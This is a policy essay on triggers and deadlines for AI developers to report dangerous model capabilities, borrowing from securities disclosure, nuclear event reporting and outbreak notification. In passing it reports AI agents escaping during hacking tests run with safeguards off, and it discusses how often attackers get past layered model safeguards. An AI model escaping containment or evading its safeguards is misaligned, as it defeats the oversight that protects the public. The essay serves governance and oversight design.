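Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* lists Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI as companies whose share sales could upend financial markets, and notes that investors are struggling to value AI's risks. A developer with listed shares must file Form 8-Ks and regular reports, and many of the items in them depend on whether information is material.

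A capability jump could easily be material to Anthropic, which depends on one family of models much as Matrixx depended on its cold remedy. A model that could do a lawyer's work unaided would raise expected sales, while one that could break encryption might lead the government to restrict it. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and earns most of its money from advertising, investors might barely notice the same result. A materiality test would then require one developer to report a dangerous ability but not another, although the danger to the public would be the same.

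Even a material jump in capability might not trigger a report, because Form 8-K has no item for one. The company could disclose it under the voluntary Item 8.01 or wait for its next regular report. It has less freedom in the registration statement it files to sell shares. In the Macquarie case, the Supreme Court noted that a company can be liable for omitting a required fact from that statement, even if nothing else in it is misleading. Anthropic therefore has more reason to describe a known danger while it is going public than in an ordinary week afterwards.

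The main objection to using materiality is that it protects investors, and most of the people an AI model endangers are not the developer's investors. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and finds that its new model can sabotage water plants. The company estimates a 5% chance of a serious attack and $10 billion in damage if one happens, so the expected damage is $500 million. If courts would make the developer pay a tenth of that, its own expected loss is $50 million, or 0.01% of its value. A reasonable investor could ignore a loss that small, so a materiality test might not require the developer to disclose the danger to people who drink the water.

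A danger to the public becomes a danger to the company once the government reacts, for instance by blocking a release, but the government can react only if it hears about the danger. A company that expects to keep the danger secret can also expect no reaction, so the people deciding whether to disclose it will see it as less material.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues make the best case for using materiality as the trigger for disclosure in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025). They argue that courts, boards and investors already understand materiality, whereas thresholds based on what a model can do are arbitrary. They propose a new item on Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on the one for cyberattacks, and a standing section on AI in annual reports. A company would file when an AI failure or change had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their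 examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of access to another company's model.

The proposal would give investors better information about companies that use AI, whose current disclosures are poor. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-Ks that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google together filed only 56 of these. Few of the filings discussed safety, and about two-thirds were positive in tone, though this share is approximate because a language model judged the tone. An SEC advisory committee has also called for more consistent disclosure about AI, including material uses inside the company, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the proposed 8-K item would not cover the model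 that can sabotage water plants, because the discovery of this ability has not yet affected the business.

Strauss and colleagues also expect disclosure to discipline companies, because investors will charge careless ones more for capital. This works less well for capabilities, because a dangerous ability may also be valuable, and news of it may raise the share price. Alarmed investors could do little except sell. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and that a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

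Securities regulators have so far worried more about companies exaggerating than about companies staying silent. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the SEC's concern with "AI washing", in which companies overstate what their AI can do. Enforcement against overstatement would not reach a developer that plays down what its model can do in a confidential test.

Materiality becomes more useful if the report is written for someone other than investors. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) treats information as material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the report's "primary users". If the primary user is an official responsible for protecting water plants, danger to others clearly counts. But judges have spent half a century working out what investors care about, with some evidence from share prices, and officials would have no comparable record of which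 capabilities turned out to matter.

### Weakened safeguards

INES, the nuclear severity scale, covers events in which safeguards weakened but nobody was hurt, and this feature carries over well to AI. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "hazard" to mean a condition of a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model is a hazard in this sense, and so is the lack of working backup generators at a reactor.

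A nuclear rating is credible because engineers understand how reactors fail and can count the layers of protection that remain. Suppose an AI developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon and uses a separate program to screen its answers. If each safeguard independently stops 99 attempts in 100, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a person who tries 1,000 times will probably get nothing. But if the attempts that get past one safeguard also get past the other, one in 100 succeeds, and the same person can expect about ten useful answers.

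This is another example of common-cause failure, and attackers make it more likely by searching for such tricks and sharing them. Nobody has decades of data on how often AI safeguards fail, so a rating from 0 to 7 would be more precise than the evidence supports.

The more basic idea behind the rating still carries over to AI. A developer can state which safeguards were working when it found a dangerous ability, which were switched off and which its testers got past. An official could act on that account without a numerical rating. OpenAI could have given such an account of its hacking tests in July 2026 before any agent escaped, because it had chosen to run them without some of the usual safeguards.

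### Unusual or unexpected

A country must consider notifying the WHO if an event is unusual or unexpected, even if no one knows the cause. This is probably the most useful criterion for AI, because it can cover an ability that nobody thought to list. It also suits the first days after a developer gets a surprising result, when staff don't yet know what it means.

Health officials can judge whether an outbreak is unexpected by comparing it with past case numbers, as in a town where leptospirosis returns after every flood. AI developers mostly compare a model with their own forecasts, so a company can claim that nothing surprised it if it made no forecast or if it forecast enormous progress in everything. A disclosure trigger based on surprise therefore needs a baseline that the developer can't choose afterwards, such as a written prediction made before training or the performance of the best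 public models.

States also have more people watching them than AI developers do. Local news reports and imported cases can expose an outbreak, but an ability in an unreleased model produces no such public evidence. Employees may talk to journalists, but journalists who quote anonymous sources can seldom show exactly what a model did.

Other developers may be the best substitute for these outside observers. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, so a government that had heard from only one of them could have asked the other. This would work only while several companies had similar capabilities. If one company were clearly ahead, its discoveries would matter most, but no other developer would be able to contradict its account of them.

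### How capabilities differ from events

An auditor's resignation and a reactor shutdown happen at definite times, but a model's ability may improve throughout training and again when engineers connect it to new software. The recorded date is when the developer chose to run a test. The same test a month earlier might have produced a weaker result, or the same result with an extra month to prepare.

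The outcome also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, a tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure. A tester who lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker needs only one success, so the test with more attempts gives a better picture of the danger. A rule that required developers to report successes without specifying the number of attempts would favour the least thorough tester.

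Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of the basic model, computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. ARI therefore recommends that the government review developers instead of individual models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds that scaffolding may bring out dangerous abilities in models well behind the most advanced ones. Such a model could become reportable years after its release, when someone outside the company builds better scaffolding for it.

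Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because, according to experts interviewed for the same paper, a test written for one company's model can't easily be used on another's. Some tests are legally risky too. Checking that a model can design an illegal drug might require someone to make the drug, and a tester who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties. A developer may therefore have good grounds to suspect that a model has a dangerous capability but no lawful way to confirm it, which is a reason to accept reports of unconfirmed results.

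Announcing an AI capability can do damage because rivals learn that a line of research works and attackers learn what to try. A public notification might help a competitor a great deal even if it omitted the method, whereas news of a failed valve at a nuclear plant gives a competitor very little.

A regulator also can't solve these problems by picking a test and a score. Epoch AI, a research group, launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A rule written in 2025 that required a report at 50% would have given one useful warning at most. With scores now close to 100%, the test can't measure another jump in ability, however large.

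A threshold based on computing power also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that if lawmakers define advanced models too broadly, they will regulate relatively harmless ones.

### Proposals for reporting capabilities

Two papers from 2024 supplied most of the ideas in later proposals. Kolt and colleagues focused on what developers should report and who should receive it. Their list for cybersecurity includes evidence that a model can compromise "cryptographic systems or protocols". Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed such findings two years later. To encourage developers to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with companies that contribute their own. Companies might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually for reporting in good faith.

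Sharing evidence of dangerous abilities beyond government could speed up the response, but more people could then leak the evidence. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could intercept reports. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They leave open whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger a report, and note that the threshold might be harder to define.

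*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a process in which "finders", including developers, outside testers and independent researchers, would send evidence to a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass serious ones to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for a threatened industry. The paper estimates that an office with 15 people and a budget of about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. In the earlier example, even the lowest of the three thresholds produced 319 reports, which is within that range.

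In the paper's fictional example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, federal experts confirm the result, and agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves little with it. This outcome depends on the developer running the right test early and on agencies repairing old systems within a year. The paper assumes that suitable tests exist and will improve, and does not try to solve the problem of testing.

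The paper calls for reporting deadlines and notes that US agencies already have one hour to report certain cyber incidents. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, published later by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends placing the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and legally requiring advanced developers to send the bureau their test results. Interest in such a channel has grown since Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, found several proposals converging on more structured exchanges of risk information between government and industry.

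ARI has concentrated on one capability, the use of AI to build better AI. In late October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on ARI's plan to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. ARI had published terms for such disclosures in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The terms apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file confidential reports every quarter. Between those reports, they would have to report any material change in the automation of their research within four business days of discovering it.

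The blueprint relies where possible on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI systems working on research autonomously and the share of their output that a human examines. Developers could add their own estimates of how many researcher hours the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements, protect companies that correct honest errors, and never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone.

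ARI gives automated AI research special treatment, partly because it could speed up progress on all the other capabilities and human oversight may shrink as it grows. Experts disagree about how far this automation has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the start of a self-improving loop, while others see ordinary tools in work that humans still direct. Quarterly figures from every large developer could help settle the disagreement.

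For other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the blueprint is less specific. Each developer's safety framework would have to state when it will notify federal authorities, and the government would set minimum standards for the frameworks. This is better than the current voluntary promises because a developer could not delete the commitment at will. But whoever writes the standards would have to decide the hardest question, which is what result should trigger the notice.

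Critics doubt that the necessary definitions exist. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this objection to the federal blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026, which relies on measures that nobody has yet developed for things such as recursive self-improvement. ARI's figures partly avoid the problem, because an auditor can measure a share of computing power without deciding whether AI is improving itself. But these figures may miss what matters, since a small amount of autonomous research could produce the most important discovery of the year.

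Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage people from reporting or fill the system with poor information. They would at first make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. This is sensible advice for harm after a model's release, which is their concern. For capabilities, however, it would make the government rely on voluntary reports at the stage when it has most time to prepare. Arnold and Llerena's approach, a broad duty to file a light report, fits capabilities better.

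### Reports on a schedule

Many of these difficulties come from trying to decide when a capability becomes reportable. Scheduled reports would avoid this problem, because each developer would describe what its best models can do at fixed intervals, such as every three months, even if nothing dramatic had happened.

Gradual change is the clearest case for scheduled reporting. Suppose the share of a developer's research computing that AI uses autonomously rises by one percentage point a week, from 20% to 33% over 13 weeks. A manager wouldn't call any single week's increase a material change, so a trigger might never produce a report, while a quarterly filing would show the whole increase.

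Scheduled reporting also makes concealment easier to punish. Under a trigger, a developer with nothing to report files nothing, and so does a developer that is hiding something. If both must file regularly, the one hiding something has to lie or leave an obvious gap. The SEC's cyberattack cases suggest a regulator can prove a false statement more easily than an unreasonable delay. Regular filing also carries less stigma, because every developer does it.

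Quarterly reporting would delay disclosure. For a finding made on a random day of the quarter, the quarter would end about 45 days later on average, and the report would come out later still. Those 45 days are half of the 90-day lead over Chinese developers that one of Reuters' sources described. Strauss and colleagues also warn that companies may organise their decisions around the reporting calendar and hold back important news.

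Routine reports can also become empty. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest US companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, and another study that found such passages superficial. A developer could write a similarly superficial paragraph about dangerous capabilities every quarter without telling officials anything useful. Scheduled reports are most useful when they must include the same checkable figures each time.

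There is a similar argument in securities regulation, where the SEC has proposed letting companies report their finances twice a year instead of quarterly. As of 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Strauss and colleagues, writing before the proposal, thought less frequent reports would be acceptable only if companies had to disclose important events more fully as they happened.

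For AI, it would be better to require both quarterly reports and notices within four days, as ARI proposes. A developer that finds its model can break a common cipher should not wait for the end of the quarter to report it, while slow progress in automated research may never trigger a notice. The quarterly figures would also help officials enforce the four-day rule. If a filing showed that autonomous research had jumped from 20% to 50% since the last one, and the developer had sent no notice in between, officials could ask when the developer learned of the increase.

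## How would a capability trigger built from these parts work?

The rule in this section uses invented numbers and is not a recommendation. It only illustrates how parts from the three fields might work together. The short list and the two-of-four test come from outbreak reporting. The question about safeguards and the option to report early and withdraw the report later come from nuclear safety.

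### The example rule

A developer must notify a regulator if its model does any of the following, even once:

- It gives a person without specialist training practical help in making a weapon that could kill many people.
- It finds a practical way to break encryption that is in wide use.
- It completes a full round of AI research, from the first idea to a better model, without human help.

Developers have already done some of the work of choosing such a list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, most of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and check test results against them. A reporting list should start below those thresholds, because officials might otherwise not hear of a danger until they had to act on it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a significant gap between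 the capabilities that staff at a hypothetical government-run AI project must report and those that would halt development.

For any other finding, a tester answers four questions. The developer must notify the regulator if at least two of the answers are yes.

| Criterion | Question for the tester |
|---|---|
| Serious | Could someone use this ability to kill people, or to shut down a service that 100,000 people depend on? |
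| Unexpected | Is the result above the range that the developer forecast in writing? If there is no forecast, answer yes. |
| Likely to spread | Will people outside the company be able to use this ability within 90 days? |
| Weakly guarded | Did testers get the model to use this ability with its normal safeguards on? If nobody has tried, answer yes. |

The developer must send the notice within 24 hours of the first credible evidence, meaning a recorded result that would meet the test if correct. The notice can be a few lines long, and the developer can correct or withdraw it. Once the developer has finished checking, the regulator rates the finding low, medium or high. The regulator must decide separately, within 30 days of the notice, whether to tell the public. If it decides not to, it must reconsider every 30 days.

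The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Moran of Texas, has some of the same parts. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about models that could materially help with cyberattacks or weapons, or that could speed up AI research unprompted. Reports would be due within seven days and could be incomplete. However, the bill's categories depend on phrases such as "serious risks to the national security", which a tester can't easily apply to a test score. The department would have 180 days to write clearer guidelines.

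### A sudden rise in finding software flaws

Suppose a developer tests its models on 200 programs, each with a serious flaw that the testers know about. Its last model found 12% of the flaws, and the developer forecast that the next one would find 15% to 25%. Partway through training, the new model finds 61%. It also finds several previously unknown flaws in software that runs many of the world's websites.

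Finding software flaws is not on the short list, so the tester turns to the four questions. The ability is serious because attackers could use flaws like these to shut down hospitals, and it is unexpected because the score is far above the forecast. Nobody has tested the safeguards yet, which adds a third yes. The answer on spread is no because the release is four months away. Two yeses are enough, so the developer has 24 hours to notify the regulator. Two careful testers would almost certainly agree that the developer must report.

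Testers might disagree if the model had scored 27%. Suppose its safeguards held in testing and the other answers are the same, so the decision depends only on whether the result was unexpected. A score of 27% is only four programs above the top of the forecast, 25%, and chance can easily move a score on this test by six programs. One tester would answer yes because the score is above the forecast, while another would answer no because the difference could be luck. The rule could require results to beat the forecast by ten percentage points, which would settle most such arguments but miss some real surprises.

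### Six months of steady improvement

Suppose another developer measures how often its best model can break into a simulated company network by itself. The success rate rises by three percentage points a month, from 20% to 38% over six months. The developer updates its forecast every month and the forecast is always right, so no result is unexpected. The safeguards hold. The developer plans to release the model at the end of month eight, so from month five the answer to the question about spread is yes.

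The duty to report then depends on whether the ability is serious, and careful people could disagree about that. One tester thinks a model that usually fails is not much of a threat. Another points out that attackers can keep trying, and that ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, will produce at least one success 89% of the time. The developer must notify the regulator in month five if the second tester's view is adopted, but never has to under the first's.

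Even under the stricter answer, the notice comes after most of the improvement has happened. One remedy is to fix the forecast for six months at a time. If the developer had forecast a range of 20% to 30% at the start, the model would have exceeded that range in month four. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar rule for harms that build up slowly, under which a sustained increase over a set period would itself require a report.

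Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports every quarter, and again each time "effective compute" grew by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If this developer's effective compute doubled every two months, OpenAI's interval would produce three rounds of testing in the six months, and the other two would produce one each.

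### A result that fails to replicate

Suppose a tester sees a model recover the secret key to a message encrypted with a common cipher. Breaking such encryption is on the short list, so one success is enough to trigger a notice, and the developer notifies the regulator the next day. On day 10, the tester's colleagues discover that someone had left the key in a file the model could read. The developer withdraws the notice and explains the mistake.

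The rule is clear here even though the result was wrong. Nuclear plants withdraw reports in the same way. TMIA's *Valve malfunction called "event," then not called "event"* reproduces one such report from October 2009. Staff at Three Mile Island reported within five hours that three safety valves had not opened as they were set to. The record, last updated seven weeks later, is marked as retracted. The malfunction had still happened, but it no longer counted as a reportable event.

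Careful people would disagree about how much checking a result needs before it is credible. A tester who has seen leaked keys before may want to search the model's files first, which is reasonable if the search takes an afternoon. But repeating the whole experiment could take ten days. The example rule allows only checks that can be finished within 24 hours.

Deciding when to withdraw is harder if nobody finds an explanation. Suppose the model succeeds once and then fails 50 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 50 would still fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time, so the failures prove little. The chance of about 150 straight failures is 5%. When withdrawing, the developer should therefore report how many times it tried.

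### When the regulator hears

Suppose a surprising result comes on day 0, colleagues replicate it on day 10, and a company committee makes a formal finding on day 30. The table compares four possible deadlines.

| Deadline | Day on which the report is due |
|---|---|
| 24 hours from the first credible evidence | 1 |
| Seven days from when the developer reasonably believes the result, as in Moran's bill | Between 7 and 17, depending on when it believed |
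| 24 hours from replication | 11 |
| Four business days from the formal finding | Between 34 and 36 |

The last deadline varies because weekends don't count. According to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a company must report a Monday event by Friday, but has until the following Monday to report a Tuesday event. The provisional notice reaches the regulator 33 to 35 days before this final report. The gap widens if the committee is slow. A formal finding on day 60 would push the final report to day 64 at the earliest, while the provisional notice would still arrive on day 1.

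Until day 10, the regulator would know only about an unconfirmed result. Announcing the result or ordering a shutdown would be foolish, but the regulator could find suitable experts and ask other developers whether they had seen anything similar.

A 24-hour deadline leaves enough time to transmit a notice. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI developer would probably spend most of its 24 hours deciding whether to send the notice.

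The NRC provides the best argument against such an early start. The deadline for its written reports normally runs from the day a technician sees a problem, even if an engineer reviews it later. In 2024 the agency changed this for seriously degraded and "unanalyzed" conditions, the category that most resembles a capability jump. If a plant can't readily tell whether it has such a condition, the deadline now runs from the end of its evaluation. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* explains that an earlier start may lead to more notices that plants later retract. In one of its examples, a test suggested that 12 pieces of nuclear fuel might be leaking, in addition to four confirmed leaks. Further checks showed that the 12 were sound and that deposits on the fuel had caused the odd readings.

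An AI regulator that copied this change would again have to wait for the formal finding on day 30. The NRC risks less by waiting, because engineers understand reactors well and its own inspectors work at the plants. A new AI regulator would have neither advantage, so it would have more reason to tolerate withdrawn notices.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose developers identify 100 candidate findings in a year, and ten deserve a notice. The table shows what the regulator receives if testers catch 80% of those ten and correctly leave out either 50% or 90% of the rest.

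| | 50% specificity | 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted notices | 8 | 8 |
| Needless notices | 45 | 9 |
| Total notices | 53 | 17 |
| Share that are warranted | 15% | 47% |
| Findings missed | 2 | 2 |

The 90% is an assumption. The 80% and 50% are medians from Haustein and colleagues' small survey about invented outbreaks, and AI testers could do much better or much worse.

If each notice takes an analyst three days, the 53 notices take 159 working days and the 17 take 51. One analyst could handle either workload in a year. With ten times as many candidates, the lower specificity would produce 530 notices, a year's work for about seven analysts, so the time saved would start to justify the effort of making the questions clearer.

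Clearer questions may also be stricter. Suppose new wording raised specificity from 50% to 90% but cut sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The regulator would avoid 36 needless notices, saving 108 days of work, but would miss one more important finding. The time saved would not justify the change if the missed finding was a way to break common encryption.

### Gaming the rule by testing less

A company can most easily avoid sending a notice by not running the test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. When disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. A mandatory rule removes that option, which makes the information less valuable to the company, so it buys less. Depending on the costs, the mandatory rule can leave society worse off.

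Tougher enforcement doesn't solve this. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter monitoring leads companies to hide fewer results but also to look for fewer. The best policy in the paper's model may therefore allow some hiding.

Both models describe companies that test to persuade buyers. AI developers have other reasons to test, since they can hardly improve a coding model without measuring how well it codes. They would be more tempted to skip tests for abilities that no customer wants, such as helping to make a weapon, and these are some of the abilities a regulator most needs to know about.

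A regulator could require certain tests, for instance at every doubling of effective compute. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control what companies test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator would also have trouble knowing which tests to require. *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, concedes that benchmarks often miss important ones.

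Developers could also be required to register each test before running it, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Dahm and colleagues note that registration lets outsiders see whether a company chose to look for information. A developer that registered a weapons test and never reported a result would have to explain why, and outsiders would also notice if a developer registered no weapons tests.

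Outside testers can check for capabilities that the developer did not test for. By May 2026 every major US frontier developer had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But the agreements are voluntary, and a test shortly before release may come months after the ability first appeared.

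### Other ways to game it

| Part of the rule | What a developer could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | Stop each test just before the model completes a listed task | Require notice of partial success |
| Unexpected | Forecast enormous progress in everything | Compare the forecast with what the company tells investors |
| Likely to spread | Plan the release for day 91 | Ask the question again every month |
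| Weakly guarded | Attack its own safeguards feebly | Have outside testers repeat the attack |
| 24 hours | Call the result a glitch until a committee has met | Inspect test logs and staff messages |
| Withdrawal | Withdraw after a few failed repeats | Keep the record, and let the regulator rerun the test |
| Rating and publication | Play down the danger and call every detail a trade secret | Leave both decisions to the regulator |

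The NRC has dealt with the "glitch" excuse. Plants must report certain information that they have identified as significant, which could tempt them never to identify any. The NRC says a plant "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant", because its efforts to evaluate the information can show that it took the matter seriously. Similarly, a developer that assigned twelve engineers to a supposed glitch on day 2 would have trouble claiming on day 30 that it had only just noticed the problem.

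The NRC also found that some plant staff wrongly thought they did not have to formally report an event they had already discussed with its inspectors. An AI developer could make the same mistake, or pretend to, if government testers had already seen the model.

A developer could also send the regulator too many trivial notices, perhaps from fear of penalties rather than as a deliberate tactic. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that excessive fines for failing to report suspected money laundering can lead banks to report so much that the reports become less informative. Inspections may work better. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

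Moran's bill relies heavily on fines. Each violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report filed 30 days late could cost up to $60 million. That might produce the flood of reports that Takáts describes. The bill also makes honest reporting less risky, because no government could use a report to regulate or penalise the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use the report to warn a hospital about a danger. But if the report revealed that the developer had broken a safety law, they would need independent evidence to punish the developer.
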